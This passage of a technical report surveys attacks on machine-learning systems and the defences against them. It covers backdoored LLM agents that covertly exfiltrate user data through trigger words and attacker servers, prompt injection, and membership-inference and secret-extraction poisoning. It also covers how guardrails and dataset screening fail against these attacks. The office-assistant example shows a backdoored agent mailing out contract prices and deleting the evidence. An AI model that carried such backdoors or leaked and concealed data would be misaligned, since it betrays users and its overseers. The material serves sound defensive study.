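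Guardrails that checked the agents' observations and actions during use also did little to stop the leaks. The customer-service agent trained in the poisoned environment still leaked data in every triggered task with either of two guardrail products switched on. The web agent's leak rate was 84.6% with one product and 92.7% with the other, compared with 91.7% with neither. The products checked each step separately, but whether sending a customer's details somewhere is wrong depends on what the customer asked for.

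The researchers also tried Watch the Weights on the agents built from compromised base models. This method checks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to calibration examples that differed too much from the agents' real work.

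### Leaks that grow over a conversation

An agent that stores information about its users can leak more than the current request contains. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) presents an attack called Back-Reveal that steals this stored information. The attacker publishes a specialised assistant and runs a server that looks like an ordinary search or documentation service. When certain words occur together in a question, the assistant looks up what it has stored about the user and encodes the result in a request to that server. The stolen information comes from the user and need not have been in the training data.

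The triggers are words that the intended victims would use anyway, such as the names of a streaming program and a streaming site. Zhang and Pei tested three models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, as assistants for livestreamers, carers of people with Alzheimer's disease and AI students. The models made the full sequence of calls for 94.3% to 98.8% of questions containing a trigger. With triggers of two or more words, they did so for at most 0.3% of general questions. A livestreamer's questions would set off the backdoor far more often than general questions do, as the attacker intends.

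The experiments used 125,000 triggered examples for each type of assistant. The results therefore show what a model's publisher can do, but not how little poisoned data an outside contributor would need.

The server's replies can cause the agent to leak more information. A reply to a question about stuttering video might give good advice and add that connection speeds vary by provider and region. The agent then asks the user for their provider and region, and its next request sends the answers to the attacker. The reply also contains new trigger words, which keep the backdoor active even if the user's next message has none.

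Zhang and Pei estimated this growth from separate measurements and did not record it in whole conversations. They assumed a profile of ten facts, such as name and location, with up to two new facts leaking in each successful turn. The chance of success in a turn is

p = 0.97 × 0.81 ≈ 0.79,

where 0.97 is the average activation rate and 0.81 is the chance that the server's reply gets past the filters on retrieved text. Five turns would then leak about 2 × 5 × 0.79 = 7.9 facts, close to the paper's figure of 7.8.

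The researchers call this an upper bound because it assumes a user who answers every question. They also give estimates of 5.2, 2.6 and 0.8 facts for a 75%, 50% and 25% chance per turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists. These numbers do not follow from the formula printed with them, which would give only about 5.2 facts even for a fully cooperative user. Less cooperative users would probably reveal fewer facts, but the exact amounts are unreliable.

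Filtering the server's replies can interrupt the later turns. The two filtering products in the study let through 27% and 40% of replies that asked for personal details outright, but 81% and 87% of those that hinted. Neither product would have prevented the first leak, because both inspect only incoming text and the stored data leaves in the outgoing request.

### The difference from prompt injection

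Prompt injection, like the printed signs described earlier, feeds a model hostile instructions during use and leaves its weights unchanged. The agent behaves normally again once the owner removes the text from the page and from any memory that stored it. A backdoor is in the weights, so it remains after the owner clears the conversation, and any company that downloads the model also gets the backdoor.

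The environment attack uses prompt injection on the teacher to create a backdoor in the student. Boisvert and colleagues used the injected instruction itself as the trigger, so they had to check whether it would work on a student that had never seen the poisoned traces. The instruction succeeded in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks before fine-tuning, compared with 100% and 91.7% afterwards. The comparison does not include a student trained on clean traces, so some of the increase may come from the student getting better at following instructions and using tools generally.

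Published studies sometimes use "poisoning" for tampering with an agent's instructions as well as its training data. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) uses "data poisoning" to mean placing three to five malicious examples in the agent's instructions, which leaves its weights unchanged. Its detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model they learned from and 49.2% accurate on others, but those figures are not evidence about backdoors planted through training.

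### Permissions in an office assistant

Limits on what an agent may do help against both problems, because they block a harmful tool call whatever caused it. Suppose the delivery company gives a manager an office assistant that can use mail, a calendar and the web. Its base model has a backdoor triggered by the phrase "depot walkthrough", and an outsider sends the manager an invitation with that title. When the manager asks what is on tomorrow, the assistant lists the meetings correctly, but it also finds a supplier's contract in the mailbox and sends the prices to the outsider.

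| Step in the leak | Permission it needs | Restriction that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The invitation reaches the model | Reading invitations from anyone | Withhold invitations from unknown senders until the manager accepts them |
| The assistant finds the contract | Searching the whole mailbox | For a calendar question, allow access only to the calendar |
| It mails the prices to the outsider | Sending mail to any address | Allow only approved recipients |
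| Or it puts them in an invitation to the outsider | Inviting any guest | Apply the same list of recipients to the calendar |
| Or it puts them in a request to the outsider's website | Opening any web address | Allow only approved sites |
| It deletes the sent message to hide the leak | Deleting mail | Withhold this permission, and keep a log that the assistant cannot edit |

The restriction in the first row works only because this trigger comes from a stranger. It would not stop a backdoor triggered by a date or by a phrase the manager uses every week. Limiting access to the mailbox works whatever the trigger is, and it reduces the damage when a task needs mail. If the manager asks for a summary of the day's 15 messages, the assistant can leak those 15 but not the other 40,000.

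Restrictions on sending have to cover every channel the assistant can use to send data outside the company. If a company blocks outside email but not calendar invitations to outside guests, the assistant can still leak data, because an invitation can carry as much text as an email. Lists of approved destinations also fail if the attacker controls an address on the list or can read what the assistant posts to an approved site.

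Zhang and Pei recommend limiting outgoing requests to approved lists. They also propose separating tools that read private memory from tools that send data out, so that an agent cannot use both in one task without explicit permission. Under this rule, the office assistant would need the manager's approval to contact anyone outside the company after opening private mail. They did not test either measure, and the second has an obvious drawback, since answering a customer's message requires both reading and sending.

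Approval also becomes less reliable with use. Pallakonda and colleagues describe users who check each call at first, then switch to automatic approval after a run of correct results and read only the agent's summary. The company could require approval only for new recipients, which might reduce the number of messages to approve from 60 a day to three. The mail program should display the recipient and the full text itself, because the assistant's description could leave out the contract.

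The program that runs the tools has to enforce all these limits. A backdoored model may ignore a written instruction not to contact outsiders.

The sending restrictions would not stop a payload that changes something inside the company. An assistant with permission to move meetings could cancel a brake inspection without contacting anyone outside. The company could prevent this by requiring the manager to approve any of the assistant's calendar changes that affect an inspection.

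## Measuring how much private data the model gives away

Limits on an agent's tools protect the data it can look up, such as the manager's mailbox, but not the data its model retained from training. Someone who can only query a model and read its outputs may still learn about individual training records, even if nobody has attacked the training data. Planted records can make this leakage much worse, even for records the attacker has never seen.

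### Why unusual records leak

Unlike a clip of an empty road, a clip of a horse-drawn carriage may be the only one of its kind among the delivery company's million, and without it the model might get that scene wrong. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation, define memorisation by this difference:

mem(i) = performance on record i when it is in the training set − performance on record i when it is not

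Both terms are averages over many training runs, because each run is partly random. Suppose that models trained with the carriage clip label it correctly in 95% of runs, and models trained without it label it correctly in 20%. The clip's memorisation score is then 0.75. For the empty road, both figures might be 99%, giving a score of zero. A high score is a privacy problem because the model's answer on the record reveals whether the record was in the training set.

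The company can't just train its model to memorise nothing, because good performance may require some memorisation. A common scene with a wrong label also gets a high score, but memorising it is useless. Usynin and colleagues point out that mislabelled records and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training.

Researchers measure memorisation by training the model many times, leaving out many records at random in each run. For every record, they compare the runs that included it with those that did not. This gives good estimates for large datasets after a few hundred or a few thousand runs, whereas measuring one record at a time would take at least one new training run for each of the million clips.

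### How a membership test works

A strong form of membership inference uses the same comparison. The tester trains a set of shadow models, which imitate the model under test, and includes the record in the training data of only half of them. The tester measures how well each shadow model predicts the record's label and fits one bell curve to the scores from each half. The tester then scores the record on the real model and calculates the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better that score fits the curve for models trained on the record than the curve for the others.

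Suppose an outsider has a clip of a particular front door and wants to know whether the delivery company trained on it. If p is the probability that a model gives to the clip's recorded label, the score is log(p / (1 − p)). The shadow models trained with the clip have an average score of 4, and those trained without it average 2. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The company's model gives the label a probability of 98.9%, which is a score of 4.5. The likelihood ratio is

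exp(−(4.5 − 4)² / 2) / exp(−(4.5 − 2)² / 2) = e³ ≈ 20.

If the chance that the clip was in the dataset was 50% beforehand, it is now 20 in 21, or about 95%.

That result is less useful if the outsider tests many clips and few of them were in the dataset. Suppose the company used 100 of 10,000 candidate clips, and all 10,000 behave like the front-door clip. At a threshold score of 4.33, the test wrongly identifies 1% of the unused clips as training clips (the false-positive rate) and correctly identifies 37% of the real training clips (the true-positive rate). The outsider would find 37 real training clips mixed with 99 false alarms.

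Raising the threshold to 5.09 lowers the false-positive rate to 0.1% and the true-positive rate to 14%. The outsider would now flag 14 real training clips and about ten clips that were not used in training. The front-door clip, which scored 4.5, would pass the first threshold but not the second.

Privacy researchers prefer to report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, because a test's average accuracy can be close to that of guessing even when it identifies a few people's records with near certainty.

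### Duplicates

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, cite earlier work which found that duplicates significantly increase word-for-word leakage.

Duplicates can also make a membership test miss a leak. If the company has 40 copies of a clip and an evaluator leaves only one out of the shadow models' training data, the models still learn the same thing from the other 39. The scores with and without that one copy look alike, so the clip seems safe.

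In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured this masking on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They scored the test by its advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a test that is always right. For the five most affected images, removing one or two duplicates raised the advantage by an average of 0.42.

This does not mean that copying a record protects it. If all 40 copies came from one upload, the question is whether the company has 40 copies or none, which is easier to answer than whether it has one or none. An evaluator should therefore group near-identical clips and include or exclude each group as a whole.

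### Why removing exposed records is not enough

Removing outliers might reduce leakage if they leak the most. Carlini and colleagues tested this on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the set and scored each image by how often the membership test correctly judged whether a model had trained on it. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the process with the remaining 45,000. Removing the images lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

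On the full set, the test identified 1.5% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Among the 45,000 less exposed images, it identified only 0.1%. Removing the more exposed images should therefore have lowered the overall rate to 0.1%, but it fell only to 0.6%, because images that had been safe became outliers once the most extreme ones were gone. The researchers call this the privacy onion effect, since removing one layer of outliers exposes the next.

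Further experiments ruled out several other explanations. Removing 5,000 random images left the leakage almost unchanged, so the smaller dataset did not cause the effect. Removing duplicates did not eliminate the effect either. Adding 5,000 unrelated images with random labels did not restore the lost protection, which suggests that an outlier masks only images similar to itself.

A few neighbouring records can greatly change how well the test works on one record. In one case, removing 10 carefully chosen images from the training set raised the test's accuracy on a target from 66% to 81%, where guessing would score 50%. The effect was much smaller for randomly chosen targets. Removing the 25 most influential images for each one raised the average advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42.

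A leakage measurement is therefore valid only for the exact dataset used to train the model. If the delivery company deletes clips, for example because they are bad records or a customer asks, remaining clips that passed the last test could fail the next one.

### What a robot's movements reveal

Robot demonstrations can show the inside of a home or the care of a patient. Fine-tuning datasets for robots are often small, so the model sees each demonstration many times. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attacker can tell whether a demonstration was in a model's training data. They fine-tuned three models on half of the demonstrations in each of LIBERO's four sets of simulated tasks and kept the other half out of training. OpenVLA, for example, trained on about 200 demonstrations from each set.

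The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen record the model wasn't trained on. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

One test checked single records, each consisting of an image, an instruction and an action. It used only the model's chosen action and treated a close match with the recorded action as a sign that the record was in the training data. The average AUC was 0.92 on OpenVLA and 0.97 on a second model, π0-fast. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified 58% of the training records for OpenVLA and 29% for π0-fast.

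Hiding a model's internal probabilities would not reliably stop the leak. It would have helped with π0-fast, where a test that used those probabilities was almost perfect. On OpenVLA, the same test scored only 0.81, and the model's actions alone revealed more.

Results were stronger for whole demonstrations, or trajectories, because the tester could average many small clues. Comparing actions in this way gave an AUC that rounded to 1 on OpenVLA and averaged 0.97 on π0-fast. Peng and colleagues also tried a test that relied only on how smoothly the robot moved and did not need the recorded actions. It was almost perfect on OpenVLA but weak on the other two models, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.66, so smoothness is not a general sign of membership. The trajectory tests used only 100 unseen demonstrations per set, which is too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The figures reported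 at that rate describe results with no false alarms among 100.

"Black-box" tests like these still require the tester to feed the model the original camera images. When the researchers replaced the original instruction with a generic one, the performance of a test based on the model's confidence fell close to chance for single records. A visitor who only watched the robot at work could not run any of these tests, but someone who had kept a copy of the recordings could, including an owner checking whether a company had used them without permission.

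The team tried five ways to reduce the leak on OpenVLA, using one set of tasks. Without them, the AUC was about 0.92 and the robot completed about 70% of its tasks. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them reduced the leak but sharply lowered task success, because the robot needs the same fine detail that the test exploits. Randomly switching off parts of the network during use worked best. It lowered the AUC to 0.72, and the robot still completed 67.2% of its tasks. Choosing actions with some randomness kept success at 72% to 74% but lowered the AUC only to 0.85.

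Stopping training early did not solve the problem either. After 1,000 steps, the AUC had already risen from 0.50 to 0.80, while task success was only 60%.

These numbers come from models fine-tuned on small sets of simulated tasks. Peng and colleagues note that membership inference is harder on models that make only a few passes through very large datasets. A vision model trained on a million driving clips may therefore leak less about each clip than a robot-arm model fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations leaks about each demonstration. The study did not test such a vision model.

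### Planting records to expose other people's

An attacker who can add records to a dataset can make an ordinary record as exposed as an outlier. To do this, the attacker needs the original record's presence to affect the model as much as possible. Adding correct copies of the target would not help, because the model would then fit the target well with or without the original.

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, explain the principle with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by a majority vote among the most similar pictures in its training set. An attacker can plant copies of the target picture with conflicting labels, so that the original has the deciding vote. The classifier then labels the target correctly only if the original is in the training set, so the membership test is always right.

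Neural networks don't classify by such a simple vote, but mislabelled copies affect them similarly. The copies train the network to predict the wrong label, which makes the correctly labelled original an outlier. The team chose 250 target images from CIFAR-10 at random and added between 1 and 16 mislabelled copies of each. They trained 128 models on random halves of the original set plus the mislabelled copies, then tested each model in turn, using the others as its shadow models.

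At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate rose from 7% without poisoning to 59% with eight poisoned copies per target. Eight copies make up about 0.03% of each model's training set. The original test found half of the targets that were in the training data at a false-positive rate of 24%. Poisoning reduced that rate by a factor of 480, to 0.05%.

For one picture of a ship, unpoisoned models that had trained on it gave its correct label a probability of 99.99% to 100%, and the others gave it 99.98% to 100%, so the probabilities did not distinguish the two groups. Adding 16 mislabelled copies to the training data lowered the ranges to 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had trained on the original picture and 0% to 2.4% for the others. Any probability above 2.4% therefore indicated that the original was in the training set. In the front-door example, widening the gap between the two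 average scores from 2 to 4 would raise the true-positive rate at the strict threshold from 14% to 82%.

Poisoning did the most harm to records that had been safest. For the 5% of images hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. With 16 copies, the attacker no longer needed to train shadow models, because a single probability threshold for all targets worked nearly as well as the full test. An attacker who had only a picture similar to the target could still run the attack, but somewhat less accurately.

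The poisoned models' accuracy fell from 92% to 88% when all 250 attacks ran at once, with up to 4,000 planted images. An attack on one person would add only a few images. However, Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide the planted copies, so a search for identical pictures with different labels could find them. They left clean-label versions of the attack to later work.

The threat is broader when two companies pool their data. Cryptographic methods let them train a joint model without showing each other their records, but neither can check what the other contributed. The team simulated a dishonest partner who supplied half of the training data and gave every image the same label. The true-positive rate across all the honest partner's images rose from 9% to 16% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The cryptography would not have prevented this leak, because the dishonest partner followed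 the training protocol.

### Extracting a secret the attacker has never seen

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have the record, or something close to it. Extraction is more serious because it gives the attacker content they did not have. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues hid a six-digit number in a model's training text and planted 64 sentences to make the number easier to guess. An attacker who used the trained model to rank the possible numbers needed a median of 230 guesses to find it, compared with 9,018 without the planted sentences.

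Al Mamun and colleagues tried to make the model produce the secret itself. Their attacker knows the form of the target record, such as a line giving a named person's social security number, but not the number. The attacker plants records with the same form but different numbers, designed so that ordinary training makes the model less likely to produce those wrong numbers. When the model also trains on the genuine record, the true number becomes more likely than the alternatives.

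The researchers planted 100 records for each of 100 secrets and measured the share of secrets that a model would generate with a probability above 50%. Among nine language models trained without poison, the highest share was 1%. With the planted records, the share was 54% to 76% for the six smaller models and at least 98% for three Llama models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. Three models that take both images and text as input gave away 83% to 90% of secrets from medical forms. The language models' scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

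In a test on a single secret, the attack worked better with 100 planted records than with 500 or 1,000, and 50 had little effect. Targeting 100 secrets in the image-and-text models required 10,000 planted records in a dataset of 200,000. The attacker also needed a model of the same design to prepare the records, and the victim model was trained on the data 20 times, which encourages memorisation. The results don't show that an attacker could extract a password by planting a few web pages in the data of a very large model trained on it only once.

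In federated learning, participants train on their own machines and share only changes to the model, not raw records. This gives an attacker more control. In the study, one of the ten participants was malicious and could change its own training procedure as well as its data. The combined language models leaked 83% to 100% of the 100 targeted secrets held by other participants, compared with at most 7% without the attack. Keeping each depot's recordings on its own computers would not protect them from a depot that an attacker had taken over.

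An attacker can also poison a pretrained model so that it leaks information about the data a victim later adds. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes such models in its survey of supply-chain attacks. A dishonest publisher could, for example, make the base model unusually bad at predicting certain records. If the model became much better at predicting one of those records after a customer fine-tuned it, that would suggest the customer had trained on that record. A company that downloads a base model should therefore measure leakage after its own fine-tuning, even if the publisher has already tested the original.

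### How poisoning can mislead the test

Poisoning can also make a membership test give the wrong answer. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) studies these tests on language models, where the meaning of membership is disputed. If a training set contains a close paraphrase of a private letter, an auditor may want to count the letter as present, and then needs a rule for how similar two texts must be, such as sharing a sequence of seven tokens.

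The attack exploits the gap between that rule and what the test measures. An attacker can plant text that is too different from the letter to count as a copy but affects the model in much the same way, so the test wrongly reports the letter as present. This could support a baseless copyright claim. The attacker can also replace a genuine near-copy with a version that still counts under the rule but has little effect on the test, which could make an honest company fail an audit of what it trained on.

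The team fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 texts containing personal details. Under the seven-token rule, poisoning reduced the best test's AUC from 0.647 to 0.089. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the test's answers were mostly reversed. A method that combines evidence from a whole dataset also failed. Its p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.999 for texts in the training data and fell from 0.952 to below 0.001 for texts outside it.

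These tests were weak to begin with, so their failure does not show that a stronger test would fail as easily. But a more accurate test would not necessarily solve the problem. Mangaokar and colleagues also proved that the better a test does on clean data, the worse it does on poisoned data, provided an attacker can find planted texts that affect the test almost exactly as the intended texts would.

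The findings are compatible with those of Tramèr and colleagues, whose attacker knows the planted records and includes them in the training data of every shadow model. Mangaokar and colleagues consider a tester who is unaware of the poison. The delivery company knows which clips it used, so it can use membership tests to measure leakage and doesn't need them to establish what was in the dataset. An outside auditor or a court should ask for the company's signed dataset records as well as a test result.

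### The limit that differential privacy sets

Measurements show how well known attacks work, but a better attack could reveal more. Differential privacy instead limits every possible attack by controlling the training procedure. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible trained models,

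P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S).

No result can therefore be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. For deep networks, the usual method limits how much each record can contribute to a training step and then adds random noise. Its guarantee is slightly weaker because it allows a very small chance of exceeding the e^ε limit.

With ε = 1, the likelihood ratio in a membership test cannot exceed e, or about 2.72. If an outsider starts with even odds that the front-door clip was in the dataset, the most certain they can become is

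e / (1 + e) ≈ 73%.

The ratio of 20 in the earlier example would be impossible. The limit applies regardless of the other records, so mislabelled copies of the clip cannot raise it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect differential privacy to prevent their attack.

The limit weakens quickly as ε rises. At ε = 10, it would allow 99.995% certainty. A model trained at that level may still resist existing attacks, but the mathematical guarantee is weak.

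What counts as one record matters just as much. If the same pedestrian appears in 40 clips and the company protects each clip with ε = 1, the limit for that pedestrian is ε = 40, which is no limit in practice. The company would have to treat all of one person's clips as a single record, which is difficult if it does not know who appears in them.

For the same reason, differential privacy offers no useful guarantee against a backdoor. Suppose a model trained without poison has a 0.1% chance of learning to ignore stickered stop signs. At ε = 1, one planted clip could raise this to at most 0.27%. With seven planted clips, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. For 250 clips, the exponent is 250ε. The noise might still weaken a backdoor in practice, but the company would have to test that.

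Protecting the 250 clips as a group as strongly as ε = 1 protects one clip would require setting ε to 0.004. That setting would equally restrict what the model could learn about any genuine hazard that appears in only 250 clips, such as horse-drawn carriages.

### The cost in accuracy

Al Mamun and colleagues' results don't support their broad claim that their attack can get past differential privacy at noise levels that keep a model usable. They trained a small language model with different amounts of noise and used the stronger version of their attack, in which the attacker also changes the training procedure. The model never generated the secret number directly. They then scored candidate numbers by how much more probable each one was under the model than similar numbers. The table shows the true number's rank and the model's loss on held-out text, where a lower loss is better.

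| ε | Loss on held-out text | Rank of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | 51–100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 51–100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 6–50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | 2–5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 1 |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 1 |

The true number ranked first only when ε was infinite, meaning the noise was too small to give any privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it scored below the average of the other candidates. The poisoning did have some effect, since without it the number never reached the top 100. However, the test covered only one secret in one model.

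The same table shows that the protection made the model much worse. Without poisoning, its loss was 0.68 with almost no noise and 4.77 at ε = 10. If this is the usual average per token, the model's uncertainty about the next token rose from the equivalent of 2 equally likely options to about 118. Such a model would be of little use for most purposes, and ε = 10 still gives only a weak formal guarantee. Other models and datasets may do better, and one small model is not enough to predict how much performance a driving system would lose.

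Tramèr and colleagues tested a less demanding defense that limits each record's loss but adds no noise, so it doesn't guarantee privacy. A moderate limit greatly weakened their targeted attack, though the ordinary membership test still worked. A much stricter limit reduced the ordinary test almost to chance but lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%. Even then, poisoning could triple the test's success at low false-positive rates.

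Part of this drawback is unavoidable, because a rule that stops one record from having much influence protects the person in an unusual clip but also limits what the van can learn from that clip. The company can avoid the trade-off for details the model doesn't need, such as recognizable faces and passwords, by removing them before training.

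## Screening the dataset before training

A team has to go through the whole dataset before training to remove faces and passwords, and it can look for poisoned and mislabelled records at the same time. Running the fastest checks first leaves fewer records for the slower ones. Each check assumes that bad records differ from good ones in a particular way, and it will miss bad records that don't. The table lists the checks in that order and shows how each applies to the delivery company's 250 clips of stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit".

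| Check | What it assumes about the anomaly | Would it find the 250 clips? |
|---|---|---|
| Format and source | It is malformed or comes from an unusual source | Only if the contractor's work stands out |
| Duplicate search | The same content appears many times | No, if the clips show different signs |
| Label-error search | Its label differs from the labels of similar records | Probably |
| Outlier search | The bad records share a feature that sets them apart from others with the same label | Perhaps, depending on how many good clips have that label |
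| Verified examples | It resembles bad records that someone has already confirmed | Probably, once the company has confirmed a few |
| Language-model review | The fault is visible in the record or the batch | Probably, because the label contradicts the picture |

### Format, source and duplicate checks

A format check confirms that each record has the expected structure. For the delivery company, a script could check that every clip opens, that its timestamps run forwards and that its location is on a route a van drove that day. In a robot's log, the state recorded at the end of one step should match the state at the start of the next. An attacker who alters only one of the two leaves a mismatch that a script can find. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, point out this weakness in their own attack on robot data. They also tested a version that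 leaves no mismatch, and it still worked but did less damage.

Source checks use the provenance records to compare contributors and labellers with one another. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned malware classifiers, recommends keeping public submissions separate from trusted collections. It also recommends extra checks on any record whose label sources disagree or whose label has suddenly changed.

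An ordinary hash finds only exact copies of a file, so finding near-copies requires a hash that tolerates small changes or a comparison of the files' structure or features. Yang and colleagues studied an attack that used up to 100 slightly different versions of each file. To counter it, they suggest limiting the number of very similar files or their weight in training, but they did not test this defence.

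Most groups of near-duplicates in driving data will be harmless, since a van waiting at a red light records almost the same picture for a minute. The groups to examine first are those whose copies have conflicting labels. The conflicts may be simple mistakes, but an attacker can also plant such copies to expose someone else's record to a membership test.

### Searching for wrong labels

A common way to find wrong labels is to compare each record with its nearest neighbours. A model first converts every record into a feature vector, a list of numbers taken from its inner layers. For each record, a method called Deep k-NN then finds the k records with the most similar vectors and flags the record if its label differs from the most common label among them. The stickered stop signs should lie close to ordinary ones, whose labels would contradict "speed limit". The company should take the features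 from a model that has not trained on the suspect clips, because a model trained on them may have learned to group stickered signs with speed limit signs.

This method has to come after the duplicate search. Otherwise, a hundred near-copies with the same wrong label would be one another's nearest neighbours, and the method would not detect the error because their labels would all agree.

Deep k-NN can also catch some clean-label poison, because the alteration may move a record's features towards another class. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested it on CIFAR-10 after poisoning 500 of the 50,000 training images without changing their labels. Across nine settings, it removed an average of 205 to 406 images, including 19 to 219 poisoned ones. It can stop some attacks even when it misses most of the poison. In one setting, an attack that had succeeded in all 20 trials failed in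 all 20 after the method removed about 176 of the 500 poisoned images.

For text, a team can look for single words that have too much influence on the label. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) trains a small temporary model on the dataset, deletes one word at a time from each record and measures how far the model's score for the recorded label falls. It averages the falls for each word across all records with that label, then removes the records that contain the words with the highest averages. The method assumes that a trigger affects the label more strongly and consistently than ordinary words do, even if the trigger looks natural in context. One test attack used the word "fever" to push a medical classifier towards diagnoses related to hypertension.

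Afane and colleagues report that the method detected such attacks and added 19% to 32% to the time of a single fine-tuning run. But it flags every word above a chosen percentile, so it will flag some words even in a clean dataset. In film reviews, these might include "excellent", which is a valid reason to call a review positive. Someone therefore has to check the flagged words before deleting the records.

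### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced an outlier search that researchers still use as a standard comparison. It assumes that the poisoned records under one label share a strong feature that the clean ones lack. The team first trains a model on the suspect data. For each label, it takes the feature vector R(xᵢ) of every record from one of the model's later layers and subtracts the mean vector R̄. It then finds v, the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most, and gives each record the score

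τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

A record's score is the squared length of its projection on v, so records far from the mean in that direction score highly. The team estimates the largest possible number of poisoned records, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring records from every label, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. If the delivery company estimated at most 250 poisoned clips and had 40 labels, it would discard 375 clips from each label, or 15,000 in total.

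The method works if the poison affects the direction v. Suppose that poisoned records make up a share ε of a label, and that their average lies a distance d from the average of the clean ones. The gap between the two groups adds

ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance along the line between them. Choose units so that clean records have a variance of 1 in their most variable direction, and let d be 10. If 5% of the records are poisoned, the gap adds 4.75, so v will point roughly towards the poison. But if the company has 50,000 clips labelled "speed limit", its 250 bad ones are only 0.5% of them, and the gap adds about 0.5. The direction of greatest variation might then be the difference between day and night, and the method would discard unusual night scenes.

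Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups almost completely if d² is at least 6/ε, which means a distance of about 11 at a 5% share and about 35 at 0.5%. They did not look for the smallest distance that works, so a smaller one may be enough.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 mislabelled images with a small mark, equal to 5% of the images with the chosen label, were enough to plant a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of marked test images. Adding marked car images to the cat images raised the largest singular value of the model's learned features, which measures their spread along the direction of greatest variation, from 1,017 to 1,884. Removing the images farthest from the average along that direction and retraining brought the error rate on marked images to within one percentage point of a clean model's. The same calculation on the raw pixels failed because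 the mark stood out only in the learned features.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a method that also starts by training a model on the suspect data. The method records the activations of the model's last hidden layer, separates them by label and reduces each vector to a few dimensions. It then sorts the records under each label into clusters, normally two. Spectral signatures rank records along one direction, whereas activation clustering relies on the poison forming a separate group.

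The sorting step will split the records under a label into two groups even if none are poisoned, such as stop signs by day and by night. The team therefore needs another test to decide whether either group is poisoned. It can treat a group as suspect if it is much smaller than the other, or measure how clearly the two are separated. It can also train a new model without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If the new model classifies most of the "speed limit" clips as stop signs, their labels are probably wrong. This last test would help little against clean-label poison, because those records look like their label.

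### How these methods perform in later tests

Both methods were developed against attacks with visible triggers and wrong labels, and they performed poorly against the subtler attacks that soon followed. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images that each contained 100 poisoned ones. The defender knew which category was affected and removed 135 images from each set. In most sets, none of the removed images was poisoned, and the best result removed about half of the poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) similarly reports that clustering could perfectly separate images with a perceptible trigger but not those with a subtler one.

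The test for well-separated groups can also mislead. Tao and colleagues compared clean sets of images with sets that also contained images with triggers, using natural backdoors they found in ordinary models. The separation scores overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

In results from 2026, how well screening worked depended heavily on the attack. Han and colleagues tested activation clustering on four clean-label backdoors, each of which poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. It reduced the success rate of one attack, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%, though the model's clean accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. It barely affected the other three, whose success rates stayed between 89% and 94%. SPECTRE, a later refinement of spectral signatures, reduced the four success rates to 12%, 90%, 56% and 76%.

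In the malware study by Yang and colleagues, the poisoned files are valid programs that resemble normal ones, but the antivirus products that supply the training labels mislabel them. The researchers combined the verdicts of 13 products and trained eight kinds of classifier on the resulting labels. The poison was meant to make the classifiers misjudge 60 specific files, half of them malware and half harmless. The poison for each target file made up 0.06% of the training set, and the poison for all 60 made up 3.7%.

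Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 92% of cases. The researchers then tried six defences, including spectral signatures and a filter based on training loss. Most of them removed the 5% of records in each class that looked most suspicious. On average, the attack still succeeded in 82% to 87% of cases, and in 89% to 93% when a single antivirus product supplied the labels. The researchers explain that most of these defences rely on poisoned records looking abnormal in some way.

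A driving company that uses one automatic labelling model has a similar weakness. If that model mislabels clips that look ordinary, an outlier search is unlikely to catch the errors. The company would need labels from a second, independent source for at least a sample of the ordinary-looking clips.

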